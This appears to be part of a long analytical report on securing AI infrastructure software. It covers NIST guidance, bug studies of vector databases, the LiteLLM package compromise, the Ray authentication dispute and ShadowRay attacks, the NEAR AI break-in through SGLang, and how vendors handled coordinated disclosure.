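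Booth, Ogata and colleagues (2025) propose two new practices in a draft revision, *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2*, one on continuous improvement and one on reliable updates. The second includes releasing updates in stages and letting customers return to an earlier version, while protecting against attackers who try to reinstall a vulnerable one. Several of the draft's new examples suit AI infrastructure software well. These include choosing input formats that are easy to validate, giving high privileges only to the code that needs them, and considering whether to share threat models with customers. The draft was open for comment until 30 January 2026, and in April NIST's project page still listed version 1.1 as final.

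The AI companion, SP 800-218A, is *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* by Booth, Souppaya and colleagues (2024). It adds recommendations for AI to version 1.1, such as protecting stored model weights as carefully as source code. It also warns that some complex models are hard to inspect and might hide code that runs undetected. It says developers should check all code for vulnerabilities before using it, whether people or AI wrote it.

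The companion covers only part of the example. It applies to developing models and integrating them into other software, but not to deploying or operating AI systems. It therefore applies when the team chooses a language model and connects it to the service, but not when a customer runs the finished product. It is meant for organisations whose software "leverages" a generative or dual-use foundation model, which could include the makers of inference servers. It seems not to cover a vector database that only stores and compares numbers, and arguably not the embedding worker either, since an embedding model generates no text or images. The general framework covers any kind of software, so developers of vector databases still have official guidance, but little of it is specific to what they build.

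### What the tests have to reach

Bugs in existing vector databases are a good guide to what the team should test. Xie, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding Bugs in Vector Database Management Systems*, collected 1,671 apparent bug fixes from 15 open-source vector databases, including Chroma, Qdrant and Milvus. They removed changes that fixed no bug and split those that fixed several, which left 1,463 bugs with these symptoms:

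| Symptom | Share of bugs |
|---|---|
| Wrong behaviour, such as missing or incorrect search results | 57.3% |
| Crash | 15.1% |
| Failure to build, install or start | 10.2% |
| Missing or misleading logs and documentation | 10.1% |
| Slowness or excessive use of resources | 7.3% |

More than half of these bugs left the database running but behaving incorrectly. Fuzzing that only looks for crashes would miss most of them.

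Xie and colleagues also traced the bugs to 31 recurring causes. Query-handling code accounted for 48.6% of the bugs and configuration for 26.5%. The search index, which most distinguishes a vector database from other databases, accounted for only 4.0%. Developers fixed 706 bugs by correcting or completing the program's logic and 188 by adding checks and safeguards. Checking inputs is therefore worthwhile, but by these figures it would have been the main fix for only about one bug in eight.

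The study covers all kinds of bugs, but several of the 31 causes would be security problems in the team's service. A faulty filter could show one department another department's passages. If the index isn't updated after someone deletes a salary table, the table could still turn up in searches. A missing check on a vector's length could crash the database or, in C++ code, make it read outside a buffer.

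Permission errors caused about 32 of the bugs, or 2%. The true share is probably higher, because users complain when a permission check wrongly blocks them, but few will notice or report one that lets them see too much. The percentages also depend heavily on Milvus and Vespa, which supplied nearly half of the bugs, all from fixes made in the last months of 2024.

The figures are little help in choosing a programming language. Qdrant, which is written mostly in Rust, had the highest share of crashes among its bugs, at 40.7%, but that is only 11 of 27. In pgvecto.rs, also written in Rust, crashes made up 13.4% of 113 bugs. Xie and colleagues link Qdrant's bugs to its decision to build its own storage system, which seems a better explanation than the language.

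Wrong search results are hard to test for because large vector databases return approximate answers, which a test can't simply compare with a single correct list (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Reliable Vector Database Management Systems*). To measure quality, the team can run an exact search on a few thousand passages and require the index to return, say, 95% of the same results.

Security tests can be stricter, because some rules apply no matter how approximate the search is. A search must return only passages that belong to the caller's department and haven't been deleted. The team should test both rules for every kind of request, including lookups by identifier, where Chroma dropped its tenant filter. Wang and colleagues point out that vectors with more numbers take longer to compare, which slows automated testing. But a permission test doesn't need realistic embeddings, so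 it can use vectors of eight numbers instead of 1,024, and each comparison then takes 1/128 as much arithmetic.

Other tests follow from the causes in the study:

- Start the service in every supported configuration and compare the network ports that are actually open with a list of those that should be. This would have revealed that PyTorch ignored the private address in vLLM's settings.
- Send a request without a valid login and with a damaged body. The service should refuse the login and never report an error in the body.
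- Upload, delete and search at the same time.
- Cut the power or stop the process during an upload, then restart. A power loss once left a pgvecto.rs database unrecoverable.
- Fuzz the document reader with damaged files, and send the index empty vectors and vectors containing NaN.

In the draft framework, Booth and colleagues also recommend adding a test for every reported vulnerability, so that a later change can't bring it back. Software with few recorded vulnerabilities still needs just as much testing. For example, Wang and colleagues counted two recorded vulnerabilities in Chroma in 2025, and HiddenLayer published five more the following year.

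### Dependencies, signatures and component lists

Most of the code in the team's service will come from other people's libraries. Suppose the upload interface uses LiteLLM to pass questions to the inference server. On 24 March 2026, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the public site from which most Python developers install libraries. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), OSV's *PYSEC 2026 2* (2026) and Coopersmith's *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added* (2026) all confirm the attack.

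The malicious code collected cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, encrypted them and sent them to a web address that looked like LiteLLM's own. In version 1.82.7, the code was in the gateway's main program. Version 1.82.8 added a file of a type that Python reads whenever it starts. Coopersmith reported that the theft then happened every time Python ran, even if nobody used the installed package.

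LiteLLM suspects that the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner that its developers ran in their build process. Attackers had compromised Trivy earlier and apparently used stolen credentials to upload the malicious packages directly to PyPI. The malicious code was never in LiteLLM's public source code, so customers could not have found it by reviewing that code.

It is unclear how long the packages were available. LiteLLM says PyPI quarantined them after about 40 minutes. But according to NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* (2026), an alert from the English health service, they went up at 10:39 UTC and PyPI quarantined them at 13:38, almost three hours later. LiteLLM advises anyone who installed the library without choosing a version between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC to check their systems, and it is safer to assume the longer period.

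Pinning the library to an exact version, preferably with a hash of the file, would have protected the team. LiteLLM's official Docker image pinned its dependencies, and customers who ran it were unaffected. But pinning also stops security fixes from arriving automatically, so the team needs a tool that proposes updates and a person who approves them. The team could wait a few days before accepting routine updates, which would have avoided this attack, and install urgent security fixes at once.

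A signature lets customers check that a release comes from whoever holds a secret key. LiteLLM began signing its Docker images with version 1.83.0-nightly, and recommends that customers take the matching public key from a point in the project's history that nobody can alter later. Signing these images is useful, but the March attack came through PyPI and didn't affect them. The signing key also has to be out of reach of whatever attackers compromise. For example, a scanner used in the build process should run in a separate job that can't read the signing key or the password for publishing releases.

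Comparing the package with its source code would have exposed the attack directly. LiteLLM later did this for the releases it audited between 1.78.0 and 1.82.6, and all of them matched. Reproducible builds, in which anyone who builds the same source gets an identical file, make this comparison easier for customers. NIST's draft also recommends that developers who can't confirm where a ready-made program came from should build it themselves from source code they have checked.

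After an attack, customers need to know quickly whether they have the affected version. A component list, or software bill of materials (SBOM), records every library in a release, including those that other libraries bring in. LiteLLM warned that some people had installed it this way, without choosing it, and published user-contributed scripts that search a whole organisation's build logs for the two affected versions. A company with a component list for every release could have checked the lists instead, although these wouldn't cover developers' own laptops. A component list can't prevent an attack, but build tools can generate it automatically, and the team's customers will need it too.

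The team's design would have limited the damage. The inference server is inside the company, so the upload interface does not need to contact the internet. If the operator had blocked the interface's outgoing connections, the malicious code could still have read the keys but would have had trouble sending them out, an obstacle it would not have faced on a developer's laptop.

### What it costs

The checks would probably slow the software only slightly. If they took as long as zwang86's did in SGLang, at most 500 nanoseconds per message, checking all 10,000 passages of the largest permitted document would take at most 5 milliseconds. Separating departments would use more memory. With the 70-billion-weight model described earlier, ten departments with separate cache salts could each need their own copy of the 2,000 tokens of instructions. Together, the ten copies would take up 6.6 gigabytes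 of GPU memory, compared with 0.66 for one shared copy.

How many compatibility problems a change causes depends mostly on when a developer makes it. The team has no customers yet, so it can require a key without breaking anyone's system. A project with customers often has to make such a change in stages, as Qdrant did with the keys for its clusters.

Staff time is the largest expense and the least well measured. Booth and colleagues write in the draft framework that security takes less effort and money the earlier developers address it, but they give no figures. The figures for NVIDIA's pre-contest audit imply at most about 0.6 months of one engineer's time per flaw found. That excludes repairs, and it doesn't show how much time prevention would have saved. Google's experience with Rust suggests that a safer language can save review time once a company has paid for the training.

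Developers of young projects can reasonably object that they lack the time and money for all this. Many new projects never attract users, so months of security work on them would protect nobody. Researchers may redesign their code every week, and volunteers have no budget for an audit. A project that spends its first six months on permissions and signatures may lose its users to one that spent that time on features.

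This is a good argument for postponing some of the work. Developers can add fuzzing, signed releases and component lists later without changing how anyone uses the product. The message format, the order of checks and the rules on who may choose a model are harder to change later, because other code soon depends on them. At the start, a team can choose JSON over pickle and check the login before reading the request body with very little extra work. SGLang's developers have to replace pickle in code that other people's systems already depend on.

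An early project can also limit who can attack it. If the service listens only on 127.0.0.1 and refuses to bind to any wider address, its developers can put off certificates and per-person quotas until someone wants to use it from another machine. They would still need to pin their libraries, since the malicious LiteLLM packages also worked on laptops that accepted no connections.

The objection remains strong for volunteer projects that suddenly become popular, because their workload grows much faster than their resources. NIST's guidance offers them little specific help so far. In April 2026, NIST listed a version of its framework for open-source software only as under consideration.

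## Who is responsible when a server is left open to the internet?

Strangers can often take over a server because the vendor shipped it without a login and the customer then connected it to the internet. Each can reasonably argue that the other should have prevented this. The vendor of Ray, an open-source system for running AI workloads on many machines, has had this disagreement with researchers since 2023, and attackers have meanwhile broken into exposed Ray servers.

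### The dispute over Ray

A Ray cluster has a head node, which assigns work to worker nodes. Users start a job, such as training a model, by sending it to the head node's Jobs API. The API shares a port with the dashboard, a web page for monitoring the cluster. In August 2023, the security company Bishop Fox told Anyscale, which maintains Ray, that neither the dashboard nor a second interface, Ray Client, required a login by default. According to Bishop Fox (2023), anyone who could reach either one could run commands on every machine in the cluster. The finding became CVE-2023-48022, with a severity score of 9.8.

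Anyscale replied that November in *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023). It had fixed the other four flaws but did not accept that the missing login was a flaw. Ray is designed to run code that users send, so Anyscale placed the security boundary outside the cluster and told customers to keep untrusted machines away from the cluster. One of the four fixed flaws let a malformed web address run code on the dashboard, but Anyscale pointed out that anyone able to send that address could have submitted the same code as an ordinary job.

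Bishop Fox's findings support part of this argument. The attack worked through two ports, and another researcher, Bryce Bearchell, had reported a variant that used a third. A login on the dashboard alone would have left the other two open, whereas a firewall can cover all three. Anyscale also feared that a login would provide only a "facade of security", because customers would trust it too much and stop isolating their clusters. A login also does not protect against malicious colleagues who have one.

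The strongest counterargument is that a program can run code on purpose and still check who is sending it, as SSH, the standard tool for controlling a remote machine, does. In its point about the malformed address, Anyscale assumes that everyone who can reach the dashboard is allowed to run jobs, which the researchers disputed. An intruder could also get much more than computing time. Bishop Fox notes that, by default, Ray's machines on Amazon's cloud had full permissions over the customer's virtual machines and stored files. Ray offered optional certificates, but an operator who used them still couldn't let a colleague view the dashboard without also letting that colleague run jobs.

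Customers also received mixed advice. Ray's security documentation told them to isolate their clusters. But Oligo Security found that Ray's official guide for Kubernetes, a system for managing containers on many machines, encouraged them to let the dashboard accept connections on every network interface. The industry experts Oligo consulted didn't know that the dashboard accepted jobs.

Anyscale was right that a login can't replace isolation, but that is a reason to have both. The company partly conceded this in the same reply, writing that "reasonable minds can differ" and promising to add authentication in a future release, without giving a date.

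### ShadowRay

In March 2024, Oligo reported that attackers were exploiting the lack of a login to break into Ray clusters, and named the campaign ShadowRay. The oldest intrusion it found dated from 5 September 2023, eight days after Bishop Fox's private report and more than two months before the details became public. Most of the clusters Oligo identified already contained cryptocurrency miners or reverse shells, which let an attacker control a machine remotely.

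Oligo found hundreds of compromised clusters, and since each consists of many machines, it also wrote of thousands of compromised servers. It told TechTarget, for the article *Unpatched flaw in Anyscale's Ray AI framework under attack*, that it had observed about 500 exposed internet addresses, which could belong to hundreds of organisations. These figures are compatible because one address can represent a whole cluster, but none of them is a count of victims.

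Oligo also valued the machines and computing power that attackers might have taken over at almost a billion dollars. Amazon's most expensive cloud GPU machine cost $858,480 a year, so a billion dollars would have rented about 1,165 of them for a year. The estimate is plausible only if many of the machines were this expensive or there were several thousand cheaper ones. It measures what attackers could use, not what victims lost.

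The stolen data may have mattered more than the computing time. Job histories on the dashboards showed that attackers had copied password hashes. Oligo also found that compromised machines held database passwords, SSH keys and access tokens for OpenAI, Hugging Face, Slack and the payment company Stripe. It is unclear how many of these the attackers used.

Anyscale told TechTarget that its customers were not affected and that none had reported related malicious activity. Oligo was describing people who ran the open-source version themselves, so the two accounts are consistent. Within a day or so, Anyscale released a tool for checking whether a cluster was exposed. TechTarget calls it an authentication tool, but Anyscale's statement describes a configuration check, and Ray had no token login for another 20 months.

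The dispute made the problem harder for customers to notice. The CVE Program, which issues the identifiers, had marked the flaw as "disputed". The tag doesn't mean the program agrees with either side, but many security scanners ignore disputed records. Oligo found that OSV's database didn't list the flaw at all. OSV now has a record, *CVE-2023-48022*, that shows both the 9.8 score and the dispute.

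### How many servers are exposed?

A second campaign was under way by November 2025. In *ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) report for Oligo that different attackers had been exploiting the same missing login, possibly since September 2024. The attackers first sent many dashboards a harmless job that made the machine contact an address they controlled, so they could see where their jobs would run. They then used Ray's own scheduler to start their software on every machine in the cluster. Lumelsky and Elbaz write that the attackers "just used Ray's features as designed", which is close to how Anyscale had described the problem two years earlier.

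The miners often used only about 60% of a cluster's processors to avoid attention, and they shut down rival miners. The attackers also used some compromised clusters to search for further victims or attack other websites. One compromised cluster had more than a thousand machines and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent. Another server exposed 240 gigabytes of a company's source code, models and datasets. GitHub blocked the attackers' account on 17 November, but they opened a new one within two hours.

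Lumelsky and Elbaz used Shodan to count more than 230,000 Ray servers reachable from the internet. An attacker could take over fewer than that, because some were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. Oligo had confirmed only an unspecified portion as vulnerable or already compromised. The growth since 2024 is uncertain. The article compares the new figure with "the few thousand" seen earlier, which would be an increase of around fifty times or more, but its map caption gives a tenfold increase.

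A scan shows that something at an address responds like a particular program. To learn whether a stranger could take it over, a researcher must also check whether the server is genuine, whether it requires a login, and whether its version and settings make an attack possible. Few published counts include all these checks. Wiz's count of Redis servers is one of the more useful because it shows that only about 18% of exposed servers required no login. Tonglet's count for Chroma covers only version numbers.

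A reachable Ray server is probably more likely to be exploitable than a reachable Redis server. Genuine Ray dashboards from before late 2025 had no token login, so anyone who could reach one could exploit it unless the operator had put a proxy with its own login in front. Still, 230,000 is an upper limit on the servers this scan found, and the article doesn't estimate how many were honeypots.

### A vulnerability record that lasted six days

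Anyscale announced built-in authentication on 21 November 2025, three days after Oligo published its second report. *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025) describes a shared token that every machine and user of a cluster attaches to each request. Ray drops any request without it. The announcement says the feature would ship as "an opt-out", which normally means that it is on by default. However, version 2.52.0, released on 26 November, shipped with it turned off.

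On the same day, the security company VulnCheck issued CVE-2025-34351 for this default, crediting the researcher Jonathan Leitschuh. VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* scores it 9.3. The CVE Program rejected the record on 2 December because, according to NVD, it "did not identify a valid vulnerability based on the vendor's product security model". NVD later added a second reason, that the new record conflicted with CVE-2023-48022.

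The ruling settles whether this default gets its own CVE, but it doesn't show that the default is safe. With its original settings, Ray 2.52.0 still ran jobs for anyone who could reach it. Under the program's reasoning, what counts as a vulnerability depends partly on what the vendor says its product defends against. This makes some sense, because otherwise researchers could file a CVE against every program that lacks a protection its vendor never promised. But it also lets a vendor keep an insecure default off the list by declaring that the network must be safe. By the standard in CISA's first principle, which is whether a vendor's customers suffer break-ins, Ray's default was a failure whatever its CVE status.

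The two Ray records are also hard to reconcile. The program rejected the newer one but kept the older one, which NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023) still marks as disputed. The older record's description lists only versions 2.6.3 and 2.8.0, although it includes a note that customers can choose to use tokens from 2.52.0 onward. A company that relies on matching version numbers against CVE records could therefore miss a newer cluster running without tokens.

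### Why a private network was not enough

A different flaw, CVE-2025-62593, undermined the assumption that network isolation makes a login unnecessary. It affected developers who ran Ray on their own laptops, where no outside machine could connect to it directly. Saglam (2026) explains in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* that a malicious web page open in the developer's browser could send Ray a job, because the browser was already inside the network boundary.

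Ray had tried to prevent this by rejecting requests labeled as coming from a browser. Chrome users were not at risk because Chrome doesn't let a page change that label, but Firefox and Safari do. Browsers also normally restrict how a page communicates with other sites, so the researchers used DNS rebinding, a known trick that makes a local program appear to belong to the attacker's site.

Version 2.52.0 fixed the flaw with stricter checks on where a request comes from. In August 2026, CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, and gave federal civilian agencies three days to act. A token would also have stopped the attack, because a malicious page can't read or guess it. Saglam now recommends tokens even on laptops and calls isolation and authentication "complementary controls, not alternatives to each other". Anyscale's critics made much the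 same argument in 2023.

### Ray's default today

Anyscale has changed the default in stages:

| Ray version | A script starts a cluster on one machine | An operator starts a head node without a token |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2.52.0 | No token login exists | Starts without a login |
| 2.52.0 to 2.58 | No login unless the user turns it on | Starts without a login unless the operator turns it on |
| 2.59 and 2.60 | Login on, with an automatically created token | Starts without a login and prints a warning |
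| From 2.61 | Login on, with an automatically created token | Refuses to start unless the operator has turned the login off |

In mid-November 2026, Ray's documentation still described version 2.61 as a coming release. Until a customer upgrades to it, a cluster of several machines can run without a login if nobody has created a token. In 2.61, according to Ray's development documentation, an operator who wants an open cluster has to set that explicitly on every machine, and a machine whose setting doesn't match the cluster's can't join. The design for the leave assistant follows the same rule, so the assistant won't start on a reachable address without a key.

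The change was slow partly because every machine and user of a cluster needs the same token, so workers can't connect if someone upgrades without distributing it first. Even so, more than three years passed between Bishop Fox's report and a release that protects every cluster by default. Anyscale's hosted service already had similar authentication, as Saglam acknowledged in 2025. Users of the free version lacked a basic protection that paying customers had, though there is no evidence that Anyscale withheld it to sell the hosted service.

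Tokens also have limits that justify some of Anyscale's original caution. They never expire, and everyone who has the token can run any code. Ray also sends tokens unencrypted over ordinary web connections, so anyone who can watch the traffic can copy one. Ray's documentation therefore warns against exposing a cluster to the internet without encryption, even with tokens on.

### The break-in at NEAR AI

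Customers of a hosted service depend on the provider for protections they can't install themselves. NEAR AI, which runs open models for others and promises that it can't read their prompts, had a break-in of this kind in November 2026. It was both a customer of SGLang, the free inference server it ran, and a vendor to its own users.

NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (9 November 2026) says an intruder used a flaw in SGLang to run code on one inference server and from there reached other parts of the company's infrastructure. NEAR AI reported the flaw to SGLang's developers, which suggests it may have been new to them, unlike the pickle flaws published earlier in the year. The company gave no CVE number and didn't describe the cause, so it is unclear whether a newer version of SGLang would have prevented the break-in.

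| Data | What NEAR AI reported |
|---|---|
| Accounts of about 100 users | The intruder downloaded email addresses and names, and for some accounts also plan and balance details |
| 18 agents on an older system | The intruder retrieved chat histories, settings and logs |
| API keys of two cloud customers | Exposed in logs and since revoked |
| Requests on the affected server on 8 November | The intruder could have read them, including those in confidential mode |
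| Stored conversations and files in Private Chat | No sign of access |

The first two losses came from systems the company was already phasing out. The account details were in an internal system behind Private Chat, a discontinued product that was evidently still running, since NEAR AI took it offline after the break-in. The 18 agents, programs that carry out tasks for their owners, were on what the company calls a legacy deployment. Old systems often get less attention than new ones but hold the same kinds of data, so switching these off promptly would have reduced the harm.

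### What confidential computing protected

NEAR AI relies on confidential computing for the privacy it promises. The processor encrypts the memory of a protected environment, called an enclave or trusted execution environment, with a key that stays inside the hardware. The company that owns the machine can start and stop the enclave but can't read what is in it. Before sending any data, a customer can ask for an attestation, a statement signed by the hardware that contains a hash of the software loaded into the enclave. If the hash matches that of published code, the customer knows which program will receive the data.

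Confidential computing protects prompts from a curious employee, and from an intruder who controls the host machine but not the enclave. It can't hide them from the inference server, which has to read a prompt to answer it. The flaw let an intruder run code inside that server, so the encryption didn't protect the prompts. NEAR AI acknowledged that confidential computing doesn't protect against a vulnerability in the software running inside the enclave.

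Attestation wouldn't have warned customers either. It identifies the program the machine loaded, and a copy of SGLang with an undiscovered flaw still has a valid hash. If an attacker later exploits the flaw in memory, the hash computed at the start stays the same. NEAR AI publishes the code and settings of its confidential service so that anyone can check them. That helps researchers look for flaws, but few customers could be expected to find one in an inference server themselves.

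The 18 agents were outside the protected environment, so encryption couldn't have helped them. Confidential computing also doesn't limit where an intruder can go next. NEAR AI hasn't explained how the intruder moved from the inference server to its internal systems. A provider can generally make such movement harder by keeping administrative credentials off inference servers and blocking any connections those servers don't need, as in the embedding worker's design.

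NEAR AI responded quickly after detecting the intruder. It ended all active sessions, revoked administrative credentials, replaced the agents' tokens and installed a fix for SGLang on every inference server. It contacted the affected users individually with steps to take, and said it would make any notifications that regulators required. It published an account one day after the date on which the intruder could have read requests, and admitted that these included confidential requests. The account didn't say when the intruder first got in or how many people had sent requests to the affected server, so customers who used confidential mode that day can't tell from it whether their requests were exposed.

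### Dividing the duties

The Ray and NEAR AI cases suggest giving each duty to whoever can carry it out. Only Anyscale could change Ray's default for everyone, and only the operator of a self-hosted cluster could configure its firewall. NEAR AI's users couldn't update SGLang, restrict its network access or read the server's logs, so these duties fell to NEAR AI, even though it hadn't written the faulty code.

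Vendors can also take over tasks that once belonged to customers. According to Ray's documentation, KubeRay, the tool that manages Ray on Kubernetes, can create a random token and give it to every machine in a cluster once the customer enables authentication. Anyscale reports that recent versions also support network restrictions, automatic certificates and role-based permissions. Red Hat's OpenShift AI 3.0, a supported product that includes Ray, enforces isolation and authentication around each cluster by default, so customers no longer have to set up these protections themselves using Ray's security guide.

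The table applies this division to the three common ways of obtaining AI infrastructure software. It does not cover legal requirements. "Project" means the developers of open-source software, and "provider" means a company that runs the software for others.

| Duty | Self-hosted open source | Supported product | Managed service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defaults | The project requires a login, or refuses to start on a reachable address without one. The customer keeps it on. | The vendor ships a tested configuration with protections on. The customer reviews any exception. | The provider secures every setting that customers can't see. Customers check the few they control. |
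| Network limits | The project listens on 127.0.0.1 and documents every port. The customer sets up the firewall and scans for open ports. | The vendor supplies and enforces isolation rules. The customer decides who may connect. | The provider separates inference servers from the internet and from its own internal systems. |
| Credentials | The project makes tokens easy to create and replace. The customer distributes and protects them. | The vendor automates their creation and distribution. The customer decides who gets access. | The provider keeps customers' keys out of logs and its own keys off inference servers. Customers protect their keys and replace any that leak. |
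| Updates | The project publishes fixes and lists the affected versions. The customer installs them. | The vendor tests and delivers fixes for every included component. The customer installs them. | The provider updates all its servers and switches off retired systems. |
| Logs | The project records logins, jobs and changes to settings. The customer stores and monitors the records. | The vendor turns logging on at no extra charge. The customer monitors the records. | The provider monitors its servers and gives customers a record of activity on their accounts. |
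| Incident notice | The project warns of flaws and dangerous settings, even disputed ones. The customer tells its own users about a break-in. | The vendor warns customers directly. The customer tells its own users. | The provider tells affected customers what the intruder took, when, and what to do. Business customers tell their own users. |

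## Are reported flaws repaired in time?

Vendors of AI infrastructure software have repaired some reported flaws within weeks and left reports of others unanswered for months. Attackers have tried to exploit newly published flaws within a day or two. A server's safety therefore depends partly on how quickly the vendor writes a fix and the customer installs it.

### How coordinated disclosure works

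In coordinated disclosure, a researcher tells the vendor about a flaw privately and allows time for a fix before publishing the details. The process usually has five steps:

1. The researcher sends a report with enough detail to reproduce the flaw, often to the vendor's security address or through a private form on GitHub.
2. The vendor acknowledges the report, checks it and agrees a publication date with the researcher.
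3. The vendor writes and tests a fix.
4. The vendor or the researcher obtains a CVE number from an organisation that the CVE Program has authorised to assign them.
5. The vendor releases the fix together with an advisory that lists the affected versions. The researcher can then publish the details.

If all goes well, customers can install the fix by the time attackers learn of the flaw. If the vendor doesn't reply, the researcher can ask a coordination centre such as CERT/CC to try other contacts, assign the CVE number and set a date for publication. Researchers often set a deadline too, such as ZDI's 90 days, because a vendor could otherwise keep a flaw secret indefinitely by doing nothing.

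The process can also go wrong after the vendor has written a fix, as it did with the Ollama flaw that could leak other users' prompts. According to the timeline in Indusface's *Bleeding Llama (CVE-2026-7482)*, Ollama's developers shared a fix on 25 February 2026, 23 days after Dor Attias of Cyera reported the flaw, but left him to obtain the CVE number. Attias warned them the next day that operators would remain exposed if the release didn't say that it fixed a security flaw. MITRE, which runs the CVE Program, did not answer his request on 2 March or his reminder on 26 March. He then turned to Echo, another organisation authorised to assign CVE numbers, which assigned one within two days and published it on 1 May. Operators waited 65 days between the fix and the public warning. Cyera estimated that about 300,000 Ollama servers were reachable from the internet, but did not say how many ran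 a vulnerable version.

### Seven reports compared

| Program and flaw | Private report | Publication | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triton, the chain found by Wiz | May 2025 | August 2025 | Available at publication |
| Ollama, leak of other users' prompts | 2 February 2026 | 1 May 2026 | Shared on 25 February |
| Ollama, Windows updater | Late January 2026 | 29 April 2026 | In the source code on 11 May |
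| SGLang, CVE-2026-3059 and CVE-2026-3060 | 4 February 2026 | 12 March 2026 | Version 0.5.10, by 7 April |
| SGLang, CVE-2026-7301 and CVE-2026-7304 | 10 March 2026 | 18 May 2026 | None at publication |
| Chroma, CVE-2026-45829 | 17 February 2026 | 18 May 2026 | None by late October |
| LMCache, CVE-2026-105192 | — | October 2026 | Version 0.5.6, after publication |

The Triton report went as intended. NVIDIA had about three months to prepare a fix, and customers could install it by the time Wiz described the flaw. NVIDIA also has paid security staff, which many of the other projects may lack.

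Orca Security reported the flaws to SGLang's maintainers and to CERT/CC on the same day. CERT/CC invited the maintainers to join the case on 9 February and set publication for 26 March, 45 days later. It wrote to them directly on 17 February, planned to ask CISA for help, and wrote a patch itself, which it offered them on 3 March. The maintainers did not respond to any of this. Orca and CERT/CC then published about two weeks before the planned date. Antiproof had independently found one of the same flaws and reported it to SGLang on 10 March, the day before Orca published. By 7 April, CERT/CC had updated its notice to say that version 0.5.10 addressed the flaws. The maintainers had been silent for 36 days when CERT/CC published, and a fix followed within 26 days.

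SGLang's maintainers showed some concern for security by reviewing zwang86's proposed repair in public and debating it in detail. But CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) reports that they did not answer CERT/CC about the flaws Antiproof found. They also did not answer about a flaw involving malicious models or about the backup subsystem flaw that became public in July. In the July notice, CERT/CC nevertheless credited them with "strides" in removing pickle. They seem to have been improving the code without talking to the people who reported flaws in it. Those people couldn't know whether a fix was coming, so they had little reason to delay publication.

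Chroma's developers did not respond, privately or publicly. Tonglet wrote to their security address on 17 February and to other company addresses a week later. In March, Tonglet tried IT-ISAC, a group where technology companies share threat information, and in April tried all the earlier channels again, along with social media. HiddenLayer published the flaw 90 days after the first message. Another researcher, Azraelxuemo, says they reported the same flaw in November 2025 and heard nothing, according to SecurityWeek, which also asked Chroma for a statement. HiddenLayer's June advisories on further Chroma flaws still recorded no response, and in mid-June GitLab's advisory database for open-source packages listed no solution.

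Chroma's usual start command runs the unaffected Rust server, so the developers may have lost interest in the Python server. If so, they could have announced that they no longer supported it. That would have taken far less work than a repair and would have warned customers to switch.

Ollama's developers answered some reports but not others. Researchers at Striga found that the Windows version did not check whether a downloaded update was genuine. The versions for other systems do, according to CERT Polska (2026), Poland's national centre for security incidents. The researchers wrote to Ollama's documented security address in late January and never got a reply, according to Help Net Security's *Unpatched flaws turn Ollama’s auto-updater into a persistent RCE vector, researchers say*. They received one acknowledgement from a maintainer's personal address, but nothing after that. CERT Polska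 took over after five weeks and published a warning on 29 April. The developers added a fix to the source code 12 days later, but it was not yet in a release when Hartmann described it in *Three Ollama CVEs in One Week*.

During the same months, they had answered Cyera's report in just over three weeks. Luck evidently played a part in whether a report reached someone who would deal with it. The problem was also at least a year old. Ventuzelo and Benazzouz say that FuzzingLabs sent its seven Ollama reports through Huntr, a site for reporting flaws in AI software, where several went unassessed for months. Some of the fixes that followed were incomplete.

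These cases probably make the record look worse than it is, because researchers are more likely to publish a detailed timeline when a vendor has ignored them. A quick repair often leaves only a line in the release notes.

### Publishing a flaw without a fix

Publishing an unrepaired flaw informs attackers before customers can fully protect themselves. But customers may still be able to reduce their risk if they know about the flaw, for example by switching to Chroma's Rust server or closing a port. Publication also seems to have put pressure on some vendors. SGLang and Ollama both produced fixes within a month of a public warning, after weeks or months of silence, but Chroma still has not produced one.

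Secrecy protects customers less if other people are likely to find the flaw. Two groups independently found one of the SGLang flaws, and two researchers say they found the one in Chroma. The Ollama flaw that sent access tokens to the wrong server was also found twice. FuzzingLabs reported it in December 2024 and got no assessment. Ventuzelo and Benazzouz say that another company's AI tool later reproduced their demonstration exactly, and that company's proposed fix received the CVE number. An attacker could have found any of these flaws the same way and told no one.

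The evidence therefore favours publishing after a fixed period, even when the vendor has not responded. To reduce the risk, researchers can first publish the affected versions, the feature involved and a way to turn it off, then wait a few weeks before publishing a working demonstration. Wiz did something similar with Triton, withholding the last steps of its attack even though a fix existed.

### How soon attackers try a published flaw

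The best public figures come from honeypots, or decoy servers. Sysdig, which sells monitoring software for cloud systems, put a vulnerable copy of LMDeploy online in April 2026. The flaw, CVE-2026-33626, let anyone who could send the server a request make it contact an address inside the operator's own network by submitting that address as the location of an image. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) reports a first attack 12 hours and 31 minutes after the flaw appeared in GitHub's global advisory database. The attacker sent ten requests over eight minutes, looking for cloud credentials, a Redis database and other internal services. No exploit code was public, but the advisory named the vulnerable file and explained the missing check.

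The second figure concerns LiteLLM. A stranger could insert database commands into the key sent with a request, and LiteLLM ran them while checking the key. *CVE-2026-42208* (Clark, 2026), also written for Sysdig, records the first attempt to exploit this after 36 hours and 7 minutes. The attacker went straight to the three tables that hold keys and passwords, but Clark saw no attempt to use anything taken from them.

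Both clocks start when GitHub added the flaw to its global database, which supplies many of the tools that alert customers. Each project had already published an advisory on its own page, where only people watching that project would notice it:

| Program | From the project's own advisory to the first attempt | From GitHub's global database to the first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| LMDeploy | 84 hours | 12.5 hours |
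| LiteLLM | 127 hours | 36 hours |

The right-hand column shows how long customers had if they relied on automatic alerts. The attackers may have had longer to prepare. Sysdig set up its LMDeploy decoy only after the advisory appeared, so it couldn't have recorded earlier attacks. Each figure also comes from a single attacker, as far as Sysdig could tell. The figures show how soon an exposed server might be attacked, but not how many were.

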